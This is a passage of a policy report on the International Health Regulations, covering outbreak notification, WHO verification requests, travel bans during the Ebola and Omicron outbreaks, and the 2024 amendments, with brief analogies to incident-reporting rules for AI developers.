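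There is no sign that Congo's government hid the epidemic. It announced the outbreak on the day its laboratory confirmed the virus. WHO also thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness", but that is weaker evidence, because WHO praised China in January 2020 while WHO staff complained in private. If Congo's government had told WHO in April that patients' samples were negative for Ebola, the statement could have been sincere and still misleading. Naming the test would have revealed the weakness, which is a good reason to require governments to report laboratory details along with their conclusions.

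### A declaration before the committee met

Tedros declared the epidemic a PHEIC within two days of the laboratory result. WHO Africa and Cullinan date the decision to Saturday 16 May, but WHO published its determination, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), on 17 May, the date Tedros gave the World Health Assembly. He said that no Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC before convening an emergency committee, according to PHM (2026), a daily briefing by the People's Health Movement. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

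This option dates from 2005, not from the 2024 amendments. Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the affected state. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee what measures to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee must first advise on whether there is an emergency. The May determination cites the paragraph on agreement. But another paragraph of Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the factors the Director-General must consider, so a government that objected could have challenged a declaration made without it. A fast declaration therefore depends on a cooperative government, and would have been much harder to make over China's objections in January 2020.

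The amendments added a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, but Tedros and the committee both decided that the epidemic did not qualify. The committee judged the risk to be high in Congo and the region but low globally. Ramakrishnan explains that the amended text also requires WHO to assess whether countries can get the health products they need. But there was no licensed vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus to distribute, and WHO expected the most promising vaccine candidate to take six to nine months to prepare.

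Speed led to one visible error. The original statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a further test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The correction did not affect the rest of the evidence for an emergency.

The epidemic grew quickly. By 19 May, Tedros had reported 30 confirmed cases in Congo, more than 500 suspected cases and over 130 suspected deaths. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebration, which could have drawn two million people, and WHO raised its emergency funding to $3.9 million. After the committee met again on 18 August, Tedros decided that the epidemic remained a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and he issued new recommendations on 24 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Unlike the May decision, which also covered Uganda, the August decision refers only to the epidemic in Congo. Some countries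 restricted travel even though WHO had advised against closing borders.

### When a state must notify

A government does not need a diagnosis before it notifies WHO. Under the decision chart in Annex 2, it must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes. The deaths of four health workers in four days from an unknown illness were serious and unusual, so the events in Mongbwalu met this threshold ten days before the laboratory identified the virus.

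States must put every Ebola or Marburg event through the four questions, whereas some diseases, such as polio caused by wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, require notification in every case. The answers can depend on a laboratory result that only the government has seen. The Tanzanian government clearly had to notify WHO if one of the patients of 2019 had Ebola, but it may have had nothing to notify if they had malaria. WHO could not tell which was true without the records it had asked for.

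Answering the questions also takes judgement, as *Global Public Health Security* acknowledges, and the annex includes examples to help. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently focal points applied the questions. They sent ten fictitious events to the focal points of 193 states, and 74% replied. A panel of experts judged that five of the events required notification. A median of 82% of focal points agreed with the panel on those five events and 51% on the other five, about what random guessing would produce.

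In the exercise, focal points were more likely to report too much than too little. That is the safer mistake for an early-warning system, provided WHO can handle the extra reports. But the officials' answers had no consequences for trade, and no minister was waiting for them. The exercise therefore measured how well officials understood the chart, and could not show how willing their governments would be to report a real outbreak.

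*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) recommended more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who apply them. *Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George) also found the chart unclear, but noted that a state must be able to detect an event before it can assess one. Clearer criteria might reduce honest disagreement, but they would have made little difference in Ituri before the alert, or in Tanzania in 2019, where WHO had already asked for specific records.

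In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. Their reasons included a belief that the outbreak was purely local, late use of the chart, and "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may be higher, since officials have little reason to admit to such decisions. Another 13% had never submitted a notification, which may only mean that nothing serious had happened in their countries. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* notes how little is known about these decisions (Talwar and Kirk, 2026).

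### How often states answer WHO

In 2025 WHO sent states 255 verification requests. States answered 61% of them within 24 hours and the remaining 100 or so late or not at all. According to Ramakrishnan, WHO's report to the 2026 Assembly gives neither the outcome of those requests nor the reasons for the delays. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked the Assembly for both. The Assembly simply noted the report by consensus.

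A trend is hard to establish. In its report for 2023, WHO wrote only that "delays continued to be observed" in notification and verification, and gave no percentage. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, publishes more detailed figures in PAHO (2021) and *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024).

| Area and period | Requests | Share answered | What the share measures |
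|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, July 2020 to June 2021 | 12 | 67% | Verification received, after 0 to 28 days |
| Americas, July 2023 to March 2024 | 22 | 86% | Verification received, however long it took |
| World, 2025 | 255 | 61% | Reply within 24 hours |

The rise in the Americas is based on few requests. Neither regional figure is comparable with the global one, because a state can verify an event weeks after the 24-hour limit. The median time to verification in 2020–21 was 1.5 days, so many of the successful replies probably took longer than a day.

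PAHO also publishes results for each country, which show differences that the regional average does not. Between July 2023 and March 2024, Venezuela answered none of its three requests, while the other ten countries that received requests answered all 19 of theirs. WHO could publish the same table for the whole world, which would show whether the 100 late or missing answers came from a few governments or from many. Some requests may also go unanswered because the focal point is hard to reach. In December 2023, PAHO could reach only 29 of the region's 35 focal points by both telephone and email.

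Most reports in the Americas do not depend on these requests. National authorities were the first source for 80% of the 118 events that PAHO assessed in that period, up from 70% in 2020–21. PAHO's media monitoring covered about 1.64 million articles and produced 1,590 potential signals, of which 22 led to verification requests. PAHO (2024), its next report, puts the share first reported by national authorities at 79%. These percentages cover only events PAHO learned of, so governments may have kept others quiet. Governments elsewhere also report outbreaks themselves. In May 2026, Tedros thanked Britain for notifying WHO of a hantavirus outbreak among a ship's passengers and crew.

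A fast reply may also contain very little. Tanzania's answer of 19 September 2019 would count as a success in the 24-hour statistic, although WHO got none of the clinical data it needed. A government that took three days to send full laboratory records would count as a failure. WHO should therefore publish two figures, one for replies within 24 hours and one for requests that produced the information WHO asked for.

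### Detection delay and disclosure delay

Detection delay is the time between the start of an outbreak and when someone recognises that something is wrong. Disclosure delay is the time from then until the government tells WHO what it knows. Talwar and Kirk note that earlier studies measured the time from the start of an event to its appearance in WHO's public outbreak bulletin. That period includes both delays and any time WHO took to publish.

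Suppose one country needs 28 days to detect an outbreak and reports it a day later, while another detects it in one day and waits 28 days to report. Both take 29 days in total. The first country needs laboratories and trained staff, but more laboratories would not speed up the second country's report because its officials already knew about the outbreak.

| Event | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
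|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 2019 | Unknown, since nobody outside the government could confirm what the illness was | WHO still lacked clinical data 11 days after its first request |
| Tanzania, 2025 | Some deaths came before WHO heard of the outbreak | Confirmation came 10 days after WHO received reports |
| Congo, 2026 | Probably four weeks to two months | Congo announced the virus on the day of the laboratory result |

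The 7-1-7 standard already separates some of these steps. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of five countries, recorded when each event emerged, when someone detected it and when the health authorities learned of it. But "notification" here means telling the responsible health authorities, so a country could meet the one-day target and still keep the outbreak from WHO. The standard would capture what happened in Tanzania only if it also recorded when the country told WHO.

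The dates are hard to collect. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that only 58 of 134 health events in Cambodia between January 2023 and July 2025 had the necessary timing data. Outside investigators can often estimate when an outbreak began from patients' histories, but establishing when officials knew about it is harder, because the government controls the messages and laboratory records that would show this. That is also why nobody can say for certain whether China met its notification deadline in the Wuhan outbreak.

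WHO (2026) launched a strategy in October that aims for every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030. Meeting that target in Ituri would have meant recognising the outbreak weeks earlier, but faster detection would not make a reluctant government share what it found.

Measuring only disclosure also gives governments no credit for surveillance, because the deadline starts when someone discovers an event. A government with poor surveillance can therefore have a perfect record of prompt notification, while one with good surveillance has more chances to be late because it finds more ambiguous events.

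AI companies could face the same incentive, whichever definition of an incident a law adopts. If the deadline starts when a frontier developer learns of an incident, a developer that barely monitors its models will face few deadlines. Regulators should therefore require a minimum level of monitoring and ask for four dates: when the model first caused the problem, when an employee or automated system first noticed it, when senior managers learned of it, and when the company told the regulator. A long delay before anyone noticed the problem would call for better monitoring, while taking too long to tell the regulator after that could justify a penalty. If the developer keeps logs, these dates should be easier to establish than the start of an epidemic, because computer systems can automatically record the time of each action.

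## Travel bans against countries that reported

Reporting an outbreak can be expensive. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in illness and lost work. According to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, reactions to that outbreak, to plague in India in 1994 and to Ebola in Zaire in 1995 prompted the revision of the old health regulations.

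The Regulations offer governments a bargain in which a country with an outbreak discloses it early and other countries refrain from restrictions that do little for health. Both principles go back to the sanitary conferences that began in 1851, as *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains. But the country with the outbreak has to disclose it before knowing whether the others will refrain. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states cannot credibly promise such restraint in advance, which gives any government that discovers an outbreak a reason to hide it.

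### What a state must do under Article 43

In February 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Afghanistan began requiring visa applicants to have a recent doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. This rule went beyond WHO's advice, so Article 43's conditions applied to it.

The measure must have a scientific basis. Ebola can take 21 days to cause symptoms, and a laboratory test may miss the virus until the third day of illness. An infected traveller could therefore get a clean certificate and fall ill weeks later, so the rule's scientific basis was weak.

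The measure must also protect health at least as well as WHO's advice would, and be no more restrictive or intrusive than reasonably available alternatives. France took the milder approach of checking the temperature of passengers arriving directly from affected countries and giving them leaflets in case they became ill within 21 days.

A state can therefore exceed WHO's advice without breaking the Regulations. Lawyers can disagree about whether a ban was proportionate, but it is much easier to check whether a government sent WHO its reasons within 48 hours, which the Regulations require when a measure significantly interferes with international traffic.

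### Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2015

WHO advised against general travel bans when it declared the Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014. By January 2015, it had counted more than 40 countries that went beyond its advice. "Very few" of them had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with traffic, and few gave a justification when WHO asked for one. WHO warned that the situation was "putting the entire IHR at risk". It did not publish exact numbers, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from its account.

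*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) gives a fuller count. Rhymer and Speare searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, wrote to embassies where information was missing, and found usable data for 187 states. Of these, 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, eight required a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one barred citizens of affected countries but admitted foreigners who had worked there.

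Entry bans were common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and Africa (18 of the 44 with data), but Romania was the only country in WHO's European region to have one. Ten high-income countries barred entry, including Canada and Australia, which denied that its visa restrictions were a travel ban. These figures cover a few weeks late in the epidemic, so they miss any measures that governments had already lifted. About a quarter of the data came mainly from travel or news websites, which may have been out of date.

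Travel companies as well as governments helped cut off the affected countries, according to *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*. Article 43 binds states, so an airline that cancels its flights does not have to justify itself to WHO.

WHO later tracked border measures more closely. In the first half of 2023 it sent all states four updates on COVID-19 restrictions through a secure website. As of 2 August, seven countries still required tests for all passengers and 28 required them for unvaccinated travellers, according to WHO. If WHO published such lists and noted which governments had explained their restrictions, it would put more pressure on those that had not.

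### Omicron, 2021

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, 15 days after the first known sample was collected. Its scientists announced the discovery publicly the next day. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries on 26 November, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries three days later. WHO urged countries to keep their borders open. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

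The bans came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 115,000 viral genomes and identified over 6,000 separate introductions into England. Six of the eight largest English chains of infection had begun before scientists in southern Africa reported the variant. Omicron kept arriving after the bans through well-connected countries that the bans did not cover.

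*Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that South Africa accounted for no more than 2% of Omicron's spread between countries. Neither result rules out that the bans briefly delayed Omicron, because nobody can observe how fast it would have spread without them. But the results make a large benefit unlikely.

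### Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 2026

On 22 May 2026, five days after the Ebola epidemic in Congo and Uganda became an international emergency, WHO advised other countries not to suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from either country. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) also asked every state to report any measure that affected international traffic.

Legal researcher Reza Khabook reports in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that the United States banned entry by travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days of the declaration, though WHO listed no confirmed cases in South Sudan at the time. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked this to the football World Cup. Khabook argues that such blanket measures are hard to reconcile with Article 43, because they depend on nationality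 instead of the risk that a traveller has been exposed. It is uncertain whether the article still binds the United States, because the country's withdrawal from WHO is disputed.

Uganda both imposed restrictions and faced them. The Jerusalem Post reported that Uganda had closed its border with Congo by the end of May and that Tedros asked it to reconsider. On 8 June he visited Uganda's main isolation centre and asked other countries to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda. According to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), he said that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the disease. Uganda called the limits on air travel unfair, according to New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). It had 19 confirmed cases at that point, and its outbreak officially ended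 on 27 August with a total of 20.

In October Uganda barred travellers who had been in Congo from transiting to other countries. Two such travellers had tested positive on arrival, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). In November it restricted cross-border travel in 34 districts and required 21 days of quarantine or monitored isolation for Ugandans returning from Congo, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Cross-Border Movement, Public Gatherings Amid Ebola Threat* (2026). These rules are easier to defend under Article 43 than the American ban because they depend on where a person has been, and 21 days is the longest usual incubation period. They may still push some travellers onto unofficial routes, where nobody screens them. Uganda's health ministry seemed aware of this, since it threatened to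 prosecute people who used such routes.

### The case for closing borders

A ban can buy time. Suppose that infections in the affected country double every three days and that a ban keeps out nine of every ten infected travellers. The number getting through returns to its earlier level once infections have grown tenfold, which takes

log<sub>2</sub>(10) × 3 ≈ 3.3 × 3 ≈ 10 days.

If infections double every three weeks, the same ban gains about 70 days. These figures are illustrative and hold only if nobody brings the virus in through a third country. They suggest that bans delay a slow epidemic longer than a fast one such as Omicron. The delay helps only if the government uses it, for example to prepare hospitals and tests. Khabook cites research showing that travel restrictions delay spread but don't prevent it, and lose their effect without testing and contact tracing at home.

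A single traveller can also start an outbreak. In 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, and the outbreak he started infected another 19 people in Nigeria. A health minister who keeps the border open and then faces such an outbreak will have to explain the decision to voters, even if WHO recommended it. However, the man had cared for a sick sibling, and that August WHO advised stopping known contacts of Ebola patients from travelling. A government could therefore support strict exit checks in the affected country without shutting out everyone who lives there.

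WHO's alerts may encourage bans. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, attribute the Regulations' failure to restrain COVID-19 border closures to side effects of the information WHO provides, not to governments making promises they never intended to keep. When WHO issues an alert asking governments to leave borders open, it also tells them and their voters which country to worry about.

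### Do expected bans delay reporting?

Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test two explanations for slow reporting, lack of capacity and lack of will. It found that both contributed to delays. Worsnop concluded that better surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also becomes less damaging to the states that do it. But a statistical study has to infer governments' motives from which states report late, and those states may differ in other ways. More than half of the period also came before the current Regulations took effect.

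Changes in the rules on meningitis provide a more direct test. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccination that cost $55, more than many of them could afford. It reportedly focused most on travellers from countries known to have meningitis, so reporting cases could make the pilgrimage harder for a country's citizens. In 1996 an international group set up by WHO began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

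The share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, then rose by about 6 points a year once reporting could bring a country vaccine. Measles reports showed no similar pattern. With measles as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became statistically uncertain, while the estimated rise was 6.6 points. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that restrictions discourage it. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which could explain part of the rise. The researchers warn that they cannot prove cause and effect.

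The 2005 revision let WHO publish outbreak news without a government's consent, which may also have changed how governments report. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, reasons that countries with close ties to major Western powers can expect aid and relatively few bans, so they report anyway. Isolated countries can expect mostly bans, so they report only if WHO is likely to expose them. Ge found that outbreak reports from countries politically distant from the United States and its allies increased after the reform, but found no such increase among countries distant from China or Russia. However, the study counts items in WHO's public outbreak bulletin, and the reform gave WHO more freedom to publish them. Some of the increase could come from WHO publishing more rather than governments being more open.

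Accounts of particular outbreaks also describe fear of economic loss. *Learning from Ebola Virus* alleges that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone gave WHO falsely low case numbers for months in 2014 to avoid restrictions, though weak surveillance could also have produced low numbers. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a field epidemiologist describes a town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists.

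Some countries have kept reporting despite bans. South Africa's scientists announced the Beta variant in December 2020, and other governments stopped flights from the country. South Africa still disclosed Omicron quickly less than a year later. Uganda continued to report Ebola cases in 2026 while protesting against the restrictions. Such examples make governments look more open than they are, because an outbreak that a government successfully hides never enters the record. Expected restrictions probably delay some reports, but the failures in Guinea and Ituri show that weak surveillance can cause long delays even when nobody is hiding anything.

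### When reporting pays

A simplified version of Laxminarayan and Malani's model shows when a self-interested government would report. Suppose that restrictions would cost it *R*, early foreign help is worth *H*, and the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway is *q*. If the outbreak comes out later, the government faces the same restrictions and the help arrives too late to matter. Reporting gives it *H* − *R*, and concealment gives it −*qR* on average. Reporting is therefore better when

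*H* > (1 − *q*) × *R*.

The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of restrictions | Chance of being found out | Value of help | Result of reporting | Result of concealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 30 | −70 | −50 | Conceal |
| Discovery more likely | 100 | 80% | 30 | −70 | −80 | Report |
| More help | 100 | 50% | 60 | −40 | −50 | Report |
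| Milder restrictions | 50 | 50% | 30 | −20 | −25 | Report |

The example leaves out the harm to other countries, which is the main reason for a duty to report. It shows why a legal duty alone may not change a government's decision. With the example's starting figures, the government saves $20 million by staying silent, and the Regulations impose no penalty to offset that.

A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to change the choice at the starting point. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, it would have to exceed $600 million. Laxminarayan and Malani also argue that WHO can usually prove concealment only after an outbreak has become an epidemic, when the country is already suffering and further punishment would do little. A government that does not intend to report also has less reason to pay for surveillance.

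Unlike restrictions that follow a report, restrictions based on suspicion encourage countries to report. The American ban covered South Sudan before it had a confirmed case, so South Sudan would have had less to lose by reporting one. This is a weak reason to ban countries that have no outbreak, but Laxminarayan and Malani suggest another way to use suspicion to encourage disclosure. WHO could offer to audit countries' negative test results, which would let low-risk countries clear themselves. Countries that refused would then look riskier, which would push more of them to accept.

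A disclosure duty for AI companies should therefore make incidents harder to conceal and honest reporting less damaging to the company. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring outside monitoring would raise the chance of discovery. Technical help in containing an incident would give companies a reason to report early even if they expect lawsuits to follow. Lawmakers could also set a much lower penalty for an incident that a company reports promptly than for one it hides, as the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell proposed for companies that report their employees' crimes. A national legislature can write that lower penalty into law, whereas WHO cannot guarantee a reporting country that its neighbours will keep their borders open.

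## Amending the rules without adding penalties

After COVID-19, WHO's members spent more than two years trying to improve the Regulations. Some governments wanted stricter duties to share information and a committee to review compliance. The amendments that the World Health Assembly adopted in June 2024 gave states clearer instructions and promised them more help, but added no penalties. Eleven states rejected them anyway, including the United States, which had supported them in 2024.

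### More than 300 proposals

The United States began the amendment process in January 2022 with proposals that included a compliance committee and faster exchange of information about outbreaks. That May the Assembly adopted only a procedural part, which cut the time states have to reject future amendments from 18 months to 10 and the wait before amendments take effect from 24 months to 12.

Other governments then proposed their own amendments. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) lists more than 300 proposals, which touched 33 existing articles and would have added six new ones. They came from 16 states, some writing on behalf of groups such as the European Union or WHO's African members. An expert committee had four months to review them all. It recommended improving compliance, sharing scientific data and the resulting benefits more fully, and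 changing the incentives that discourage countries from reporting quickly for fear of travel bans. Phelan and Gostin are describing a process they took part in, since Gostin sat on that committee and Phelan advised governments during the talks.

States negotiated the pandemic agreement at the same time as the amendments. The agreement's October 2023 draft raised the possibility of an "Implementation and Compliance Committee" of experts nominated by states, according to Spark Street Advisors, a consultancy that wrote model terms of reference for the committee.

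Governments agreed on the amendments on the last day of the 2024 Assembly, when the talks were close to collapse. The article on implementation was the last text they settled.

### What changed in the text

| Matter | Before | Since the 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Telling WHO about an event that is still unclear | A state "may" do so | It "should", in a timely manner, with no fixed limit |
| Warning other states when a government declines WHO's help | WHO "may" | WHO "should", if the risk justifies it |
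| Clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause | Covered only by the general duty to assess events | States must put them through the decision chart |
| Genetic sequences | No explicit duty to share | No explicit duty to share |
| Border restrictions beyond WHO's advice | A state must justify them | No new process to judge whether they are necessary |
| Review of compliance | States report on themselves | A committee of states also offers advice and support |

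Most of the new wording encourages states to act without obliging them to. Phelan and Gostin think the negotiators deliberately chose "should", which lawyers treat as weaker than "shall".

The amendments would have made little difference in Wuhan. The instruction on respiratory clusters makes clear that a government must assess such an event, but the old chart would probably have led to the same assessment. The amendments also don't close the gap over genetic sequences.

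Each state must now name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations at home, while the focal point continues to communicate with WHO. A single office can do both jobs, and some critics call the new authority redundant. It could still be useful in countries where the focal point has no power over other ministries, since the amendments also require states to adjust their laws or administration where necessary.

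The new alert level, the pandemic emergency, responds to the weak reaction to WHO's declaration of January 2020. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic that March, many news reports treated the word as a formal declaration, although it had no legal effect. The amended text gives the word legal effect. The World Health Assembly defined a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease. It must also be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of each, and it must need a coordinated international response involving whole governments. The higher level gives WHO no separate power to order measures.

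States also created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to review what countries need, identify possible donors and help governments get the money. States promised to "maintain or increase" their own funding, but only as far as their laws and available resources allow. They expanded the list of core capacities to include prevention, access to health services and action against misinformation, although most states had missed the deadline for the original list.

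Money has been short since then. Ramakrishnan reports that donors funded 58% of WHO's emergency appeal in 2025. WHO's contingency fund for emergencies paid out $29.4 million that year and held $17.6 million in April 2026.

### Why governments refused stronger review

Phelan and Gostin attribute the refusal to a hostile political climate, the unfinished talks on the pandemic agreement and worries about sovereignty. Their account draws on an article by the two co-chairs of the negotiations.

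The sovereignty objection is serious because closing schools or borders deprives people of income and freedom, and they can vote out a health minister but not an international committee. Governments on such a committee might also judge their rivals more harshly than their allies. The Regulations recognise each state's right to make its own health laws, although states should uphold the purpose of the Regulations in doing so.

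This argument is stronger against orders from WHO than against a duty to disclose. A government that sends WHO a laboratory result still makes every decision about how to respond. A committee could check whether the government had answered a verification request without discussing its lockdowns.

Developing countries had a different objection, about who benefits from the Regulations. The Regulations descend from nineteenth-century agreements that European states wrote largely to keep out diseases such as cholera. Phelan and Gostin argue that the later texts kept this bias towards containment, so poorer countries had to report outbreaks but were not guaranteed a share of the vaccines and treatments that followed. Foreign aid for core capacities has also favoured surveillance, which donors want, over treatment and response. *The Road to IHR Reform*, a collection from Third World Network, an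 advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, describes how these countries focused on equity from the first meeting of the working group.

A compliance committee could easily have made this imbalance worse, because checking whether a country with an outbreak missed a 24-hour deadline is much easier than checking whether a rich country did enough to help. The 2024 text requires WHO to work for fair access to health products during an emergency and to remove barriers to it. But *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, finds that WHO has limited authority to do so. States' duty to help is again subject to their laws and available resources, so rich countries avoided firm commitments too.

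The equity objection is a good reason to pair duties to report with duties to help, but it does little to justify withholding data during an outbreak, because the neighbouring countries that need the warning are often poor too.

The same bargaining has held up the Pandemic Agreement, which cannot open for signature until states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. South Centre (2026) wants the two kinds of sharing put "on an equal footing". A seventh round of talks ended in July 2026 without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). In November governments were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

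### Eleven rejections

The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Ramakrishnan counts 11 rejections and two reservations, along with eight declarations and seven statements in which states explained how they understood the text. WHO's figure of 182 states under the current text leaves out 14, three more than the number of rejections Ramakrishnan counts. Part of the difference may come from four states that had rejected the 2022 changes to the timetable. They kept the older, longer periods, so the 2024 amendments could not bind them before September 2026.

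Some governments rejected the amendments for procedural reasons rather than because they disliked them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists five EU members that rejected them: Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovakia. Austria, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands said they could not finish their domestic procedures in time. The EU's Council had asked all members to accept the amendments, but only on 26 May 2025, less than two months before the main deadline. Slovakia's objection may have been political, as it was the only country to speak against the amendments when the Assembly adopted them.

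The United States was one of 35 countries that spoke in favour that day. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered officials to stop negotiating the amendments, although the negotiations had ended seven months earlier. He also declared in the order that the amendments would have no binding force on the United States. A domestic order was not enough to opt out, but the US government also formally rejected the amendments, as South Centre (2025) records. It had until 19 July to do so, under the ten-month limit that the United States had proposed in 2022.

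### Whether the older text still binds the United States

Rejecting an amendment leaves the previous text in place, so the rejection alone did not release the United States from its duties under the 2005 regulations. Leaving WHO, which the US government says it did in January 2026, might have released it.

Phelan and Gostin, writing before that date, think the United States would probably remain a State Party. It became bound because it was a WHO member when the Regulations took effect and did not opt out, and no article ends a state's duties when it leaves WHO. A state can be bound without belonging to WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are. The Regulations let non-members withdraw on six months' notice. If that clause also covers former members, the United States would have to give separate notice to withdraw from the Regulations, and would then return to the 1969 rules.

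The United States is probably still bound by the earlier text, including the 2022 changes, though no court is likely to settle the question. The contrary argument is that the Regulations draw their force from WHO's constitution, so a state that leaves the constitution also leaves the rules made under it. This is plausible but less convincing, because the drafters required non-members to give notice and are unlikely to have wanted former members to drop out automatically.

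### A committee that cannot punish

The 2024 amendments created the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations, which is open to every State Party. It is the first body with the standing job of helping states carry out the Regulations. It pays particular attention to cooperation and finance. Under its founding article, it must assist states and not punish them, and it has no mandate to rule that a state has broken the Regulations.

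WHO scheduled the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026, with two and a half hours of discussion a day. The committee was to adopt terms of reference for itself, a subcommittee of technical advisers and the financing mechanism. All three sets needed consensus, so a single government could block any of them. On 20 July the European Commission noted that no drafts were available yet, which left governments at most six weeks to study them.

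Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) published their criticism, *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, for Third World Network on the opening day. The draft terms of reference would have had the committee work through "collaboration and peer-learning" on topics including core capacities, the handling of emergencies and border measures. The draft used the word "adherence" only for provisions "of an administrative nature", which might cover keeping a focal point's contact details up to date but hardly the withholding of patient data.

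Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar objected that the draft gave states no oversight of WHO and no role in running the financing mechanism. WHO's new duties include publishing which health products an emergency requires and whether countries can get them. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar wrote that WHO had published no such information for the Ebola emergency declared in May 2026. They did not ask for stricter review of governments.

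Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar also criticized the subcommittee. The committee's chair and vice-chair would choose its expert members with help from WHO staff, and the subcommittee could report through a presentation instead of a published document. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar feared that WHO staff would end up setting the agenda. Experts may still judge a country's laboratories more fairly than delegates from its allies or rivals would. The complaint about unpublished reports is stronger, because publicity is one of the few ways to put pressure on countries in a system without penalties.

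The committee is too new to judge by its results. The Assembly will review how the amended Regulations are working in May 2027.

### Help or penalties

The decision to build a committee that only helps reflects a theory of why states break agreements that the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed in the 1990s. They argued that most governments intend to keep their promises but fail because the text is unclear, they lack money or skills, or change takes longer than expected. They therefore favored explaining the duties, funding them and talking to governments that fall behind over imposing sanctions, which they considered expensive and rarely helpful.

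The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance often means only that an agreement requires little beyond what states would have done anyway. When a duty requires a real sacrifice, each state gains by breaking it while others keep it, so the agreement needs a way to penalize cheating.

Several cases fit the first theory. A fine would not have helped Guinea in 2014 or Congo in 2026 recognise Ebola sooner. Far more states submitted their annual self-assessments after WHO simplified the form. African countries reported meningitis more often once reporting could get them subsidised vaccine. When focal points were given fictitious outbreaks, they disagreed about which ones to notify, so they needed clearer criteria.

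The second theory explains other failures better. Chinese laboratories had the genome of the COVID-19 virus and the means to publish it, but the government forbade them to. Tanzania's government could have sent WHO its patients' records. Rich countries had lawyers and scientists who could have explained their travel bans during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but few of these countries gave an explanation. In each case, the duty was burdensome or inconvenient, and governments faced no formal penalty for ignoring it.

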